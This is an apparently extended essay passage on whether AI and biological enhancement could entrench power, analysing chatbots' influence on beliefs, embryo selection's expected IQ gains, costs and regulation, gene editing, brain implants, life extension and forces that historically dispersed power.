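Chatbots can help people form more accurate beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief in it fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Luettgau and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot improved people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet. A citizen with such a tool can check a minister's statistics in a minute, which used to take a journalist an afternoon.

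People are poor at judging whether the AI they use to check facts is accurate. In the 2026 study of AI and expert persuaders, the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up. Costello and colleagues have since shown that chatbots can also talk people into conspiracy theories. Users of X often ask Grok whether a post is true, and Grok's answer depends partly on instructions from a company whose owner is one of the most active political voices on the site.

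Someone who doubts Grok can ask Claude or Gemini, which protects them as long as the models' owners are free to let them answer differently. A government can restrict that freedom without owning any of the companies. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. Companies can still sell other models to the public, but the order gives every developer that wants federal contracts the same reason to adjust its models' answers.

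## What biological enhancement can do today and who can buy it

The argument's fifth premise is that unequal access to biological enhancement adds to the power of people who are already rich. Nobody can reverse a person's genetic advantage the way a new owner or government can change a chatbot's answers overnight. The main enhancement on sale today is embryo selection, which can probably raise a child's expected IQ by a few points. Editing embryos, making eggs from ordinary cells and implanting electronics in the brain might eventually do more, but all three are still experimental.

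### From egg retrieval to the choice of an embryo

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) begins with about ten days of hormone injections, which make several eggs mature at once. A doctor collects the eggs with a needle, and a laboratory fertilises them and grows the embryos for five or six days. The laboratory then removes a few cells from each embryo's outer layer, which would become the placenta. The embryos stay frozen while another laboratory reads the DNA in those cells.

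Many eggs do not become usable embryos. A woman in her early thirties might produce 15 eggs, of which 12 are mature and nine fertilise. Perhaps five embryos survive long enough to be tested, and three of those have the right number of chromosomes. These figures are illustrative. Older women usually end up with fewer embryos that have the right number.

Clinics have long tested embryos for abnormal chromosomes and for diseases caused by a single gene, such as Huntington's. Patients order such tests in 44 per cent of IVF cycles, according to Mother Jones (2026). Intelligence is harder to predict because thousands of genetic variants affect it, each very slightly. A polygenic score adds up these small effects. To estimate them, researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of adults and give each variant a weight. If one variant has a weight of 0.05 IQ points per copy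 and another has a weight of −0.03, an embryo with two copies of the first and one of the second gets 0.07 points from these two variants. Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, bases its intelligence score on about seven million variants, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026).

The parents then choose an embryo from the ranking, and a doctor thaws it and transfers it to the womb. If no pregnancy follows, they can try the next one. Selection leaves the DNA unchanged, so the parents get a child they could have had by luck. In 2021, Genomic Prediction, a company in New Jersey, announced the first baby selected with a polygenic score, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*.

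### The expected gain in IQ points

A short formula gives the expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score instead of choosing at random:

Gain = i(n) × √(R²/2) × 15

R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains in the population. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely people's results spread around the average. The number of embryos is n, and i(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of i(n) is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

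R² is divided by two because embryos from the same parents differ less than unrelated people do. About half of the genetic variance in a population lies between families, and parents choosing among their own embryos can use only the half within families.

Herasight, a Californian company, has a genetic score that predicts IQ with an R² of 0.164. Among one couple's embryos, the predictions would have a standard deviation of 4.3 IQ points. The highest-scoring of ten embryos would be predicted to be 6.6 points above their average (1.54 of these standard deviations). The predicted gain would be about 11 points with 100 embryos and 14 with 1,000, so going from ten embryos to 1,000 would only roughly double the gain.

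The formula assumes that every embryo can become a child. If each embryo instead has a 60 per cent chance of leading to a birth, and the parents try them from highest-ranked to lowest until one does, the gain falls from 6.6 to 5.3 points with ten embryos and from 5.0 to 3.4 with five.

It also assumes that the score predicts differences between siblings as well as differences between strangers. The Infinitesimal's *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* explains why that may be wrong. A variant can be associated with intelligence without affecting it. If such a variant happens to be common in a region with good schools, a study of strangers will give it a positive weight, but it will be useless for choosing between embryos who would grow up in the same home.

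### What the sibling studies found

Herasight tested its score on 4,642 pairs of siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a research database of British adults, after excluding all siblings from the data it used to build the score. The participants had taken a short test of 13 verbal and numerical questions, lasting a few minutes. In the population, people whose polygenic score was one standard deviation higher did 0.406 standard deviations better on the test, which gives the R² of 16.4 per cent. Between siblings the figure was 0.355, or 88 per cent as much, which reduces the gain from ten embryos to 5.8 points. A comparison of 736 pairs of American siblings and twins, aged nine and ten, gave a similar figure of 0.363.

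The 13-question test measures intelligence imprecisely. When people took it twice, their two results had a correlation of only about 0.61. Herasight corrects for this noise, which raises the sibling figure to 0.456 and the gain from ten embryos to 7.4 points. The correction is standard, and it makes sense here because parents care about a child's ability, not their score on one short test. It assumes that the stable part of the result reflects general intelligence rather than, say, a talent for arithmetic, but Herasight got almost the same answer when it combined eight different tests in another statistical model.

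Everyone who wrote the paper works for Herasight and owns part of it. The company keeps its method of building the score secret, so outsiders cannot verify the 16.4 per cent. One of the three peer reviewers recommended rejecting the paper for that reason. Herasight repeated its analysis with a score built from public data and found a similarly small drop between siblings. That makes the small drop easier to trust than the claim that Herasight's score is much more accurate than anyone else's.

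Sasha Gusev, a statistical geneticist, gives lower estimates in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. The article does not discuss Herasight's score. He uses a large study of siblings, which implies that even a perfect score of this type would explain only 14 per cent of the variation in IQ. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then gain at most 6 points. With the scores he cites, which explain 4.9 per cent, the gain would be about 3.5 points. For comparison, when the same person takes an IQ test twice within a month, the results differ by 8 points on average.

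Herasight's and Gusev's estimates are closer than they seem. Without the correction for noise, Herasight's sibling result implies that its score explains 12.6 per cent of the variation, just under Gusev's limit of 14 per cent. If Gusev's figure also comes from imprecise tests, the same correction would raise the limit to about 23 per cent. It is still unclear whether Herasight's secret method has come so close to the limit when published methods have not.

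The table applies the formula to these figures and assumes that every embryo can become a child.

| Variation explained by the score | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos | 1,000 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% (published scores cited by Gusev) | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| 12.6% (Herasight, between siblings) | 4.4 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| 16.4% (Herasight, in the population) | 5.0 | 6.6 | 10.8 | 13.9 |
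| 20.8% (Herasight, between siblings, corrected for noise) | 5.6 | 7.4 | 12.1 | 15.7 |

Other independent work also gives lower numbers. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, by Lin, Procopio and colleagues, used data from a British study that followed twins from age seven to 26. The scores it tested lost about half their predictive power when comparing siblings, according to a summary by the testing company RiotIQ. If Herasight's score lost half its correlation with IQ, the gain from choosing among ten embryos would be 3.3 points, and if it lost half of the variation it explains, 4.7 points.

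Scores have improved and may keep improving. The writer Gwern Branwen calculated in *Embryo selection* that using the best score available in 2016 to choose among ten embryos would gain about 3 points, and that the limit for scores based on common variants was about 9. Better AI may not help much. Gusev points out that neural networks have predicted blood-cell traits no better than simple methods that add up the effects of variants. Longer intelligence tests and data on rare variants would probably help more.

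### The advertised 14 points

In September 2026 Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, announced that a new model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". The company's technical paper puts the figure at 14.3, but Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that this is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. The expected gain over an average embryo is about 7 points when choosing the best of ten, and about 5 when choosing the best of five.

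The formula gives nearly the same answer. Nucleus reports that its score explains about 19 per cent of the variation between siblings (R² = 0.19), after correcting for noise, which implies a gain of 7.1 points from ten embryos. But this is not independent support for Herasight's result, because Nucleus also tested its score on siblings in the UK Biobank, using the same short test.

The expected gain over an embryo picked at random is what matters to a customer. Comparing the best embryo with the worst is misleading because nobody would choose the worst on purpose. Turley (2021) makes this point about an earlier example, in which parents had one embryo with a score in the top fifth of the population and one in the bottom fifth. Fewer than 3 per cent of couples would have such a pair to choose from.

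Even a real gain of 6 or 7 points leaves a lot to chance. If siblings' IQs have a correlation of about 0.5, the top-scoring embryo of ten would grow up to have a higher IQ than a randomly chosen one of the other nine roughly 70 per cent of the time. It would have the highest IQ of the ten only about one time in four. In September, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately pick the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal.

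### Ancestry and side effects

Most of the data behind these scores comes from people of European descent, and the scores predict less well for everyone else. In American children, Herasight's score kept 89 per cent of its predictive strength among Hispanic participants, 66 per cent among African Americans and 59 per cent among East Asian Americans, though the last figure comes from only 136 children. At 66 per cent, a gain of 5.8 points would shrink to 3.8. Families from less-studied groups would therefore get a smaller gain for the same money.

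Selecting for one trait can change others. Genetic variants associated with longer education are also associated with bipolar disorder, and Gusev estimates that choosing the embryo with the highest education score out of ten could raise the risk of the disorder by about 40 per cent. Herasight looked for similar problems with its intelligence score in American children and found mostly favourable associations, including slightly fewer autistic symptoms. But it compared children from different families, so advantages at home could explain some of the results.

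A higher IQ increases economic power only if it leads to more money or influence. Among the British siblings, each additional standard deviation in Herasight's polygenic score was associated with a family income 0.1 standard deviations higher. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos raises the score by about 1.1 standard deviations, so the expected effect on income is also small.

### Prices, customers and the law

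Genomic Prediction has charged $3,250 to score five embryos, according to Astral Codex Ten. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* reports that Nucleus launched its service at $5,999, and by November 2025 the company charged $8,999 for up to 20 embryos, according to To Vima's *Μωρά «κατά παραγγελία»* (2025). A patient in CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* paid about $10,000. Herasight charges $25,000 to test one batch of embryos for rare mutations linked to autism and schizophrenia, or $50,000 for several batches over five years, according to Vesti.bg's *В търсене на „перфектното бебе“*.

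Sequencing accounts for a shrinking part of these prices. In April 2026, GenEmbryomics and Genomic Prediction (2026) announced that they would sequence an embryo's whole genome for less than $500, though the service does not yet include polygenic scores. Once an embryo has been sequenced, calculating another score costs almost nothing, so competition could make the predictions cheap.

IVF itself is likely to remain the larger expense. One cycle in the United States costs roughly $20,000 with drugs. A couple who get three usable embryos from each cycle would need three or four cycles to collect ten. Based on Herasight's sibling result, this would raise the expected gain from 3.2 IQ points with three embryos to 5.8 with ten, at an extra cost of about $50,000. Collecting another ten would cost more than $60,000 and add 1.2 points. A billionaire can therefore buy only a slightly larger gain than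 a well-paid couple, and age can matter more than money. Spencer Moore, a senior geneticist at Herasight, and his wife ended up with two viable embryos after IVF, and choosing between two gains about 2 points.

City News Service's *Super babies?* puts the usual cost of sequencing, scoring and selection at $50,000 to $200,000. That seems too high given the companies' own prices, unless it includes several cycles of IVF. The customers are mostly technology executives, investors and entrepreneurs in Silicon Valley. At least one of Elon Musk's children was genetically screened as an embryo, according to a Washington Post investigation cited by City News Service.

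Very few people have used these services. City News Service reports an estimate of several hundred such children worldwide in 2025, and Herasight said in an undated reply on its newsletter that it had served about 80 customers. IVF accounts for about 2.6 per cent of births in the United States. In Denmark, IVF and other fertility treatments together account for about one in ten. Even if every IVF patient used embryo selection, most children would still be conceived without it. To use it, couples who can conceive naturally would have to undergo injections and surgery for an expected gain of a few points.

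American law allows parents to select embryos for intelligence, but British law forbids it, according to Futurism. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions. Some British patients have got around this by asking their clinic for the embryos' genetic data and sending it to an American company. In December 2025, the main American society of fertility doctors concluded that polygenic screening is unproven and "should not be used clinically at this time", but clinics don't have to follow its advice.

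### Where the larger estimates come from

Predictions of gains far above 7 points mostly go back to *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos, compared with the 4.3 implied by Herasight's R². By the formula, a standard deviation of 7.5 points requires a score that explains half of all variation in IQ. Choosing the best of two embryos would then gain 4.2 points, the best of ten 11.5, the best of 100 18.8 and the best of 1,000 24.3.

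Shulman and Bostrom's largest estimates come from repeated selection. A laboratory would pick the best embryos, grow stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos for the next round of selection. Each generation would take months instead of decades. They estimated a gain of 65 points after five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos, and 130 after ten rounds. They presented both figures as upper limits because returns would diminish as the favourable variants became common.

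The real gains could be much smaller. Researchers estimate the weights in a score from people with ordinary combinations of variants, and after several rounds the embryos would be unlike anyone in the data. Errors could also build up in the DNA of cells that spend months in a laboratory. Parents might object too, because if every round combined their line with embryos from unrelated couples, each parent would supply only one thirty-second of the child's DNA after five rounds.

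### Eggs made from ordinary cells

Repeated selection requires a reliable way to make human eggs and sperm in the laboratory. In 2016, Japanese scientists made eggs from the skin cells of adult mice and bred healthy pups from those eggs, but human eggs take much longer to develop and are harder to produce. Conception, a start-up backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is trying to turn blood cells into eggs. City News Service describes this work as still at the research frontier in 2026.

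A team at Oregon Health & Science University tried another method in 2025. They moved the nucleus of a skin cell into a donated egg whose own nucleus they had removed, then made the egg discard half the chromosomes, and produced 82 eggs this way. After fertilisation, about 9 per cent developed to the stage at which clinics transfer embryos, and all of these had abnormal chromosomes. The method could help infertile people, but it would not supply hundreds of embryos to choose from, because each attempt uses up a donated egg.

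Even without repeated selection, cheap laboratory eggs would let a couple choose from 100 embryos instead of three. Based on Herasight's sibling result, this would raise the expected gain from 3.2 to 9.4 points. Sequencing 100 embryos at $500 each would cost $50,000. Sequencing 1,000 would cost $500,000 and add less than 3 points.

### Editing embryos

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first children born from edited embryos, and he later went to prison. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts both strands of DNA and can damage whole chromosomes. In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported better results with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. The team edited donated embryos at two sites, one that affects cholesterol and one where an edit could prevent sickle cell disease. They found none of the large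 deletions that CRISPR had caused, according to Fanpage.it's *Prima modifica genetica di precisione di due geni in embrioni umani*. Embryos developed normally for several days if they received the editor as a protein, but stopped growing early if they received it as RNA.

Nearly 80 per cent of the edited embryos were mosaics, in which some cells carried different edits from others, according to Huxiu's *科学家精确编辑人类胚胎基因，引发“定制婴儿”争议* (2026). A test of a few cells might therefore miss errors in the rest. Egli wants to solve this problem before anyone considers using the method in patients, and opposes using it for enhancement. Dozens of countries ban editing embryos for reproduction. The US federal government refuses to fund embryo-editing research, so Egli relied on private money, including from companies. Preventive, a start-up that studies embryo editing, has raised about $30 million.

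Gene editing is much better suited to diseases with one main genetic cause than to intelligence. If each edit added a tenth of an IQ point, it would take about 60 edits to match the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos. Even if each edit worked 99 per cent of the time, all 60 would succeed in only 55 per cent of embryos. Editing, unlike selection, also requires scientists to distinguish the variants that affect intelligence from those that merely tend to be inherited with them.

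### Brain implants

Brain implants could enhance adults, so buyers would not have to wait twenty years for the benefit, as they would with changes to embryos. So far, companies have developed implants for people with severe disabilities. Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, had put its device into about 20 people by early 2026. The device records signals from the part of the brain that plans movement, which lets people with paralysis control a computer.

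Such devices restore abilities that most people already have. In 2023 a team at Stanford University used implanted electrodes to turn a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. A healthy person using a similar implant would face the risks of brain surgery and communicate more slowly than by talking.

There is some evidence that an implant can improve memory. In 2018 researchers at Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center and the University of Southern California recorded activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms memories, while people with epilepsy remembered images correctly. They then played each person's pattern back as electrical stimulation, which improved memory by about 35 per cent. The study was small, and its participants already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Epilepsy often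 impairs memory, so people with healthy memories might gain less.

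## Whether unequal access to enhancement would concentrate power

Today's enhancements are too weak and too rare to change who holds power, so the argument's fifth premise is mainly a forecast about stronger ones. The forecast assumes that the rich will get these enhancements first, that the enhancements will improve abilities that bring power, that the children of the rich will inherit the advantage, and that other people will not catch up.

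The geneticist Lee Silver (1998), in *It's not the meek who will inherit*, combined these assumptions in a story about the United States in 2350. A tenth of Americans, the "GenRich", carry artificial genes and run the economy, the media and the knowledge industry. The rest, the "Naturals", do low-paid work and send their children to state schools that teach only basic skills. In earlier centuries some Natural families bought their way into the GenRich class, but the genetic gap has since grown too wide for that. The few couples who marry across the classes are nearly always infertile.

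Silver, writing when genetics looked simpler, expected scientists to identify all 100,000 human genes within a decade and to learn what each one did within another decade or two. Humans turned out to have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and thousands of small genetic differences influence intelligence. His artificial genes are therefore a more distant prospect, but his account of how classes could form does not depend on when they become possible. Critics of enhancement still worry about a "genobility" and a "genpoor", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015).

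### The first customers

Money already limits who can use embryo selection in the United States. Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, does not cover IVF, the bioethicist Daphne Martschenko and the sociologist Sam Trejo write in *Emerging embryo-selection technologies are currently 'little more than snake oil'* (2026). The customers include two heads of AI companies, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, according to Martschenko and Trejo in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*.

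Silver doubted that laws could stop the rich from buying enhancement. A small business anywhere in the world could run a reproductive clinic, whereas a nuclear weapon costs billions of dollars and needs materials that governments control. British patients send their embryos' data to American companies, which supports his point. But a business that anyone can start is also hard to monopolise, so competition should bring prices down.

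Going first also has disadvantages, because early buyers get the weakest version and take the greatest risks. The first parents to edit an embryo for intelligence would be experimenting on their own child, so a rich couple might prefer to wait.

### The top 0.1 per cent

A small rise in a group's average can greatly increase the number of its members at the top. Suppose IQ is normally distributed with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so that one person in 1,000 scores above about 146. Suppose also that 1 per cent of children are each selected from ten embryos, and that this raises their average IQ by 7 points, roughly what the more favourable estimates give today. In a million births, about 44 of the 10,000 selected children would score above 146, instead of ten. About 990 of the other 990,000 children would also score that high, so selected children would make up about 4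 per cent of everyone above 146.

With a gain of 30 points, which no existing technology can provide, 1,378 of the 10,000 selected children would score above 146, making up about 58 per cent of everyone above that score. The table shows results under different assumptions.

| Share of births selected | Group's average IQ without selection | Gain in points | Group's share of people above 146 |
|---|---|---|---|
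| 1% | 100 | 7 | 4% |
| 1% | 100 | 14 | 14% |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 58% |
| 1% | 110 | 7 | 20% |
| 10% | 100 | 7 | 33% |

The fourth row describes children whose average IQ would have been 110 anyway, perhaps because their parents are unusually well educated. Without selection, they would have supplied 7 per cent of the people above the line. Selection therefore has a larger effect when it adds to an existing advantage. All these figures are based on scores following a bell curve, which describes real scores less reliably at the extremes, where tests have few questions hard enough to tell people apart.

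A high test score is also very different from power. Renée Adams and colleagues found from Swedish military service tests that the typical head of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. Another Swedish study, by Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues in 2023, found that ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off. The best-paid 1 per cent scored slightly lower than the people just below them. Beyond a fairly ordinary level of ability, factors such as personality, contacts, inherited money and luck seem to decide who gets to the top.

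Enhancement might therefore do more to help rich families keep power than to help anyone gain it. Talented founders often have less talented children. If two parents have an average IQ of 130 and genes account for half the variation in IQ, their children will average about 115, leaving aside the advantages of a rich home. An enhancement that added 7 points would recover almost half that loss. Morten Bennedsen and colleagues found in 2007 that Danish companies' return on assets fell by at least 4 percentage points when a relative rather than an outsider took over as chief executive. More capable heirs could reduce such losses, although a family can already avoid them by hiring a good manager and keeping the shares.

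### Height, disease resistance and intelligence

The value of a positional good to its holder depends on others having less of it. Height is partly positional. A man who is 7 centimetres taller may do better wherever people prefer tall men, but if every man is 7 centimetres taller, none of them gains that advantage and they all need more food and longer beds.

Resistance to infectious disease, by contrast, also protects people who never bought the enhancement. If each infected person would normally infect three others, and a third of the population becomes resistant, each infected person will infect only two. Bostrom (2003), in *Human Genetic Enhancements*, suggests using such effects on other people to decide which enhancements society should encourage. Martschenko and Trejo point out that freedom from chronic pain also takes nothing from anyone else. Trejo, who has chronic pain, says he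 might consider embryo selection to spare a child from it if the scores became accurate for people of every ancestry.

Intelligence is valuable partly because it puts a person ahead of others and partly because it benefits everyone. If every child gained 7 IQ points, nobody's rank would change, but more than four times as many people would score above 146. Some of them might invent things that everyone could use. According to *Enhancement and Civic Virtue* (Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, 2014), the philosopher Allen Buchanan criticises opponents of enhancement for assuming that the benefits go mainly to the enhanced person.

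Companies mostly advertise the positional benefits of embryo selection. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) describes posters that Nucleus put in the New York subway in 2025, telling parents to "Have a smarter baby". A co-founder of Genomic Prediction has said that people would be interested in a test that tripled their child's chance of getting into MIT. MIT has a fixed number of places, so each extra child admitted this way would take a place from another applicant. Martschenko and Trejo fear a "genetic arms race", in which parents pay for selection because other parents do.

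### Inheritance and marriage

Genes differ from money in that governments cannot tax them and heirs cannot waste them. In *Our Posthuman Future*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2002) warned that elites would build their social advantages into their children's genes. How far such an advantage could grow depends on whom those children marry.

A selected person with a 7-point gain who has children with an unselected partner passes on half the gain on average. If the family selected again in every generation, always with unselected partners, its gain would rise from 7 points to 10.5 and then 12.25, but would never pass 14. If selected people had children only with one another and added 7 points each time, the gain would pass 30 points in the fifth generation, born around 2146. This calculation ignores the diminishing returns that limit repeated selection. Martschenko and Trejo think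 selected people might look for selected partners. For a hereditary class to form, they would have to keep doing so for more than a century, with few exceptions.

People's beliefs about enhancement could create separate classes before biological differences do. Martschenko and Trejo argue that people who think selected children are better may treat them differently even if no real difference exists. Teachers might expect more of these children, for example, and employers might ask applicants how they were conceived. The children's advantage would then last as long as people held the belief, though a law against genetic discrimination could reduce that advantage.

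In *We will undermine the principle of equality* (2002), Fukuyama worries less about somewhat greater inequality than about losing the principle of equality. He thinks equal rights rest on human beings being much alike, so separate classes of enhanced and unenhanced people would undermine that principle. He quotes one of Thomas Jefferson's last letters, which rejects the idea that some people are born with saddles on their backs and others booted and spurred to ride them. But the best reply to Fukuyama also comes from Jefferson, who wrote in 1809 that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord over other people or their property. People already differ in IQ by far more than 7 points, and democracies still give each of them one vote. Fukuyama's fear is more plausible if the enhanced also control the army or the machines, because they would then have less need to persuade anyone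 that the arrangement was fair.

### Whether other people catch up

New technologies usually become cheaper, and some help the people who start with least. In *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, Buchanan, Cole and Keohane (2009) give the example of cheap calculators, which reduced the advantage of people who were good at arithmetic. They also cite evidence that some drugs for mental performance work best in people with lower ability. They worry about inventions that spread too slowly, because the first users may gain enough political power to dominate others. They identify monopoly pricing under patents as a major obstacle to their spread.

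They also describe a danger different from Silver's. If most people had enhancements that let them work together in new and more productive ways, the unenhanced minority might be unable to take part, much as a person in a wheelchair cannot enter a building that has only stairs. That would be a serious injustice to the minority, but the majority would hold power.

HIV treatment shows how quickly access can widen. When combination therapy arrived in 1996, it cost more than $10,000 a year. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic version for $350, and the standard treatment now costs poor countries less than $50. About 400,000 people in poor and middle-income countries were on treatment at the end of 2003. By the end of 2024, 31.6 million people worldwide were, more than three quarters of everyone with HIV. The expansion took a long political campaign and a great deal of foreign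 aid, and millions of people died before the drugs reached them.

IVF has spread much more slowly. The first IVF baby was born in 1978. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* (Munday and Savulescu, 2021) reports that forty years later IVF accounted for one in 25 births in Australia, where the government subsidises it. Clinics there tested embryos genetically in about 9 per cent of IVF cycles in 2019. If those cycles led to births as often as the others, about one Australian baby in 270 came from a tested embryo. Most couples do not need IVF, so price only partly explains its slow spread. But embryo selection depends on IVF, and a factory can make more pills far more easily than a clinic can train another embryologist. Robots that did the laboratory work could make IVF much cheaper.

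The philosopher Robert Sparrow gives a different reason to doubt that early enhancement would bring lasting power. An embryo can be enhanced only once. Sparrow (2019) points out in *Yesterday's Child* that if the technology improves quickly, children conceived in 2035 will have better enhancements than those conceived in 2030, and those conceived in 2040 will have better ones still. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015), he estimates that the period when people are at their best relative to others, now 20 or 30 years, could shrink to two or three. *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* objects that his argument depends on speculation about rapid progress. If progress is slow, enhanced people would keep their advantage for most of a career.

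Obsolescence would weaken each enhanced generation, but not necessarily a rich family, which could buy the newest version for every new child. Sparrow observes that in consumer electronics, the price of a given feature falls while the newest products stay expensive. Suppose the best enhancement on sale improves by 1 IQ point a year, and the rich get each version 15 years before everyone else. Among children born in the same year, the gap would settle at 15 points while progress continued and close 15 years after progress stopped.

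Embryo selection has improved more slowly than that. The estimated gain from ten embryos has risen from about 3 points in 2016 to 6 or 7 now. At that rate, a ten-year delay would leave a gap of 3 or 4 points, and a 40-year delay a gap of about 14. The scores would probably stop improving long before then, and everyone else could then catch up. Voters might also refuse to wait. According to The American Prospect, Fukuyama expects that if only the rich can afford genetic engineering, political pressure will force democratic governments to respond.

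### A child selected in 2026

A child born from an embryo chosen early in 2026 will turn 25 in 2051 and 55, a common age for the head of a large company, in 2081. By contrast, a company that trains a better AI model can copy it to thousands of machines within hours. Even in 2023, AI researchers estimated a 25 per cent chance of full automation by 2058, when the child will turn 32.

If machines outthink everyone, differences in intelligence between people will matter much less. In chess, an amateur using a program on an ordinary laptop can beat an unaided world champion, and the amateur's own talent makes almost no difference. Similarly, someone who controlled thousands of obedient AI advisers would gain little from another 7 IQ points, while a rival with those points but no advisers would be at a hopeless disadvantage.

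Human ability could still matter in contests that people reserve for people, such as elections, seats on boards of directors, and marriage. These contests are mostly positional, meaning that success depends on how a person compares with rivals. If AI took over the work of invention, a person's intelligence would benefit others much less, but it could still help that person win an election. Even there, each candidate could use AI to plan a campaign and write speeches.

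Embryo selection is therefore likely to come too late to determine who first controls the machines, though it could help some of those people's grandchildren keep control. If AI progress stopped well short of replacing human labour, enhanced people would gain more from their abilities, but the argument's first premise would then be false.

### Drugs and AI-driven biology

Enhancements for adults would avoid the wait, but the drugs available now have little effect on healthy people. Carl Roberts and colleagues reviewed trials in 2020 and found that modafinil, a treatment for sleep disorders, improved healthy people's performance on mental tests by about an eighth of a standard deviation. It is also cheap and off patent, so it gives the rich no advantage. Armies want stronger enhancements. In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency announced a programme to speed up learning, which aimed "to advance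 capabilities beyond normal levels", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

AI could speed up biology and so link ownership of AI to access to enhancement. OpenAI's Sam Altman has invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, a start-up that hopes to add ten healthy years to people's lives. In 2025 OpenAI announced that a model it had built with Retro had redesigned proteins used to turn adult cells back into stem cells. In laboratory dishes, the new versions raised markers of that change more than 50-fold compared with the natural proteins. This is a long way from a treatment, but if it led to one, the head of an AI company would own part of it.

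Owners of AI sometimes share its biological discoveries. In 2022 Google DeepMind published predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, which any researcher can use for free. A company that discovers a treatment also has a strong reason to sell it widely. Suppose a treatment costs $500 to produce and the company can charge only one price. It could make a profit of $150 billion by selling to 100 million people at $2,000 each, or about $100 billion by selling to 10,000 very rich people at $10 million each.

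Automation could reverse that result. If falling wages meant that those 100 million people could pay only $1,000 each, the mass market would bring in $50 billion, and the company would earn more by selling to the rich. A government could still buy the treatment for everyone if it could tax the owners of the machines. Unequal access to enhancement would then result mainly from economic power that a few people already had.

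### Longer lives

Life extension could matter more than enhancing intelligence because it would benefit people who already hold power. Nobody has yet shown that a drug can slow ageing enough to lengthen healthy people's lives. In a 2009 experiment, rapamycin, which doctors give to transplant patients, extended the lives of mice by 9 to 14 per cent, even though treatment began late in life. But many treatments that work in mice fail in people. Nobody is confirmed to have lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found in 2024 that life expectancy in the longest-lived countries had risen more slowly since 1990 than before.

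The rich already live longer than the poor without enhancement. Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2016 that the richest 1 per cent of American men could expect to live 14.6 years longer than the poorest 1 per cent. Part of the gap exists because ill health makes people poor.

Much longer lives would change politics even if everyone had them. Fukuyama points out that companies, universities and other institutions promote people as they age, which works only if those at the top eventually leave. He also argues that people form their political views by about 30 and seldom change them, so new ideas often take hold only when a new generation replaces the old one. Equal access would not solve this problem, because a young person who could expect to live another 120 years would still have to wait for older people to leave their jobs.

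Death also breaks up fortunes. If $1 billion grows by 4 per cent a year after inflation, it becomes about $10.5 billion after 60 years. If the owner dies halfway through, pays 40 per cent in estate tax and leaves the rest to two children, each child has about $3.2 billion at the end of the same period. Living another 30 years would therefore leave the owner with more than three times as much as either heir. Rich families use trusts to avoid much of the tax, so the difference would often be smaller.

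In September 2025 a microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, discussing organ transplants and the chance of living to 150. When a dictator dies in office, the regime usually survives. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that it did in 92 per cent of the 79 cases they studied from 1946 to 2014. But a dictator's death can bring large changes, as it did in China after Mao and in Spain after Franco.

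Term limits work however long people live. An American president must leave after two elected terms, even if he could expect another century of good health. Companies rarely have them. With ordinary lifespans, too few of Anthropic's seven founders will live past this century to keep their voting majority. If they lived to 150, they could keep it into the 2130s.

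## What would make concentrated power last

A longer life would protect an owner from only one of the forces that have ended concentrated power. The argument's sixth premise, that nothing undoes the result, holds only if all of these forces fail or become too weak to matter. Advanced AI would probably weaken most of them and strengthen at least one.

| Force | Earlier case | Probable effect of advanced AI on the force |
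|---|---|---|
| Death and divided inheritance | Charlemagne's grandsons divided his empire in 843 | Weaker, if AI trustees go on following a dead owner's instructions |
| Bad investment and overspending | The Vanderbilts ran through one of America's largest fortunes | Weaker, because any rich owner could buy excellent advice |
| New competitors | Personal computers weakened IBM | Weaker if the leader's AI does most of the inventing, stronger if good models stay cheap |
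| War | Japan's richest people lost most of their income share between 1938 and 1945 | Uncertain |
| Revolt | Russians overthrew the tsar in 1917 | Weaker |
| Defection by subordinates | Romania's army turned on Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989 | Much weaker, if machines replace soldiers and officials |
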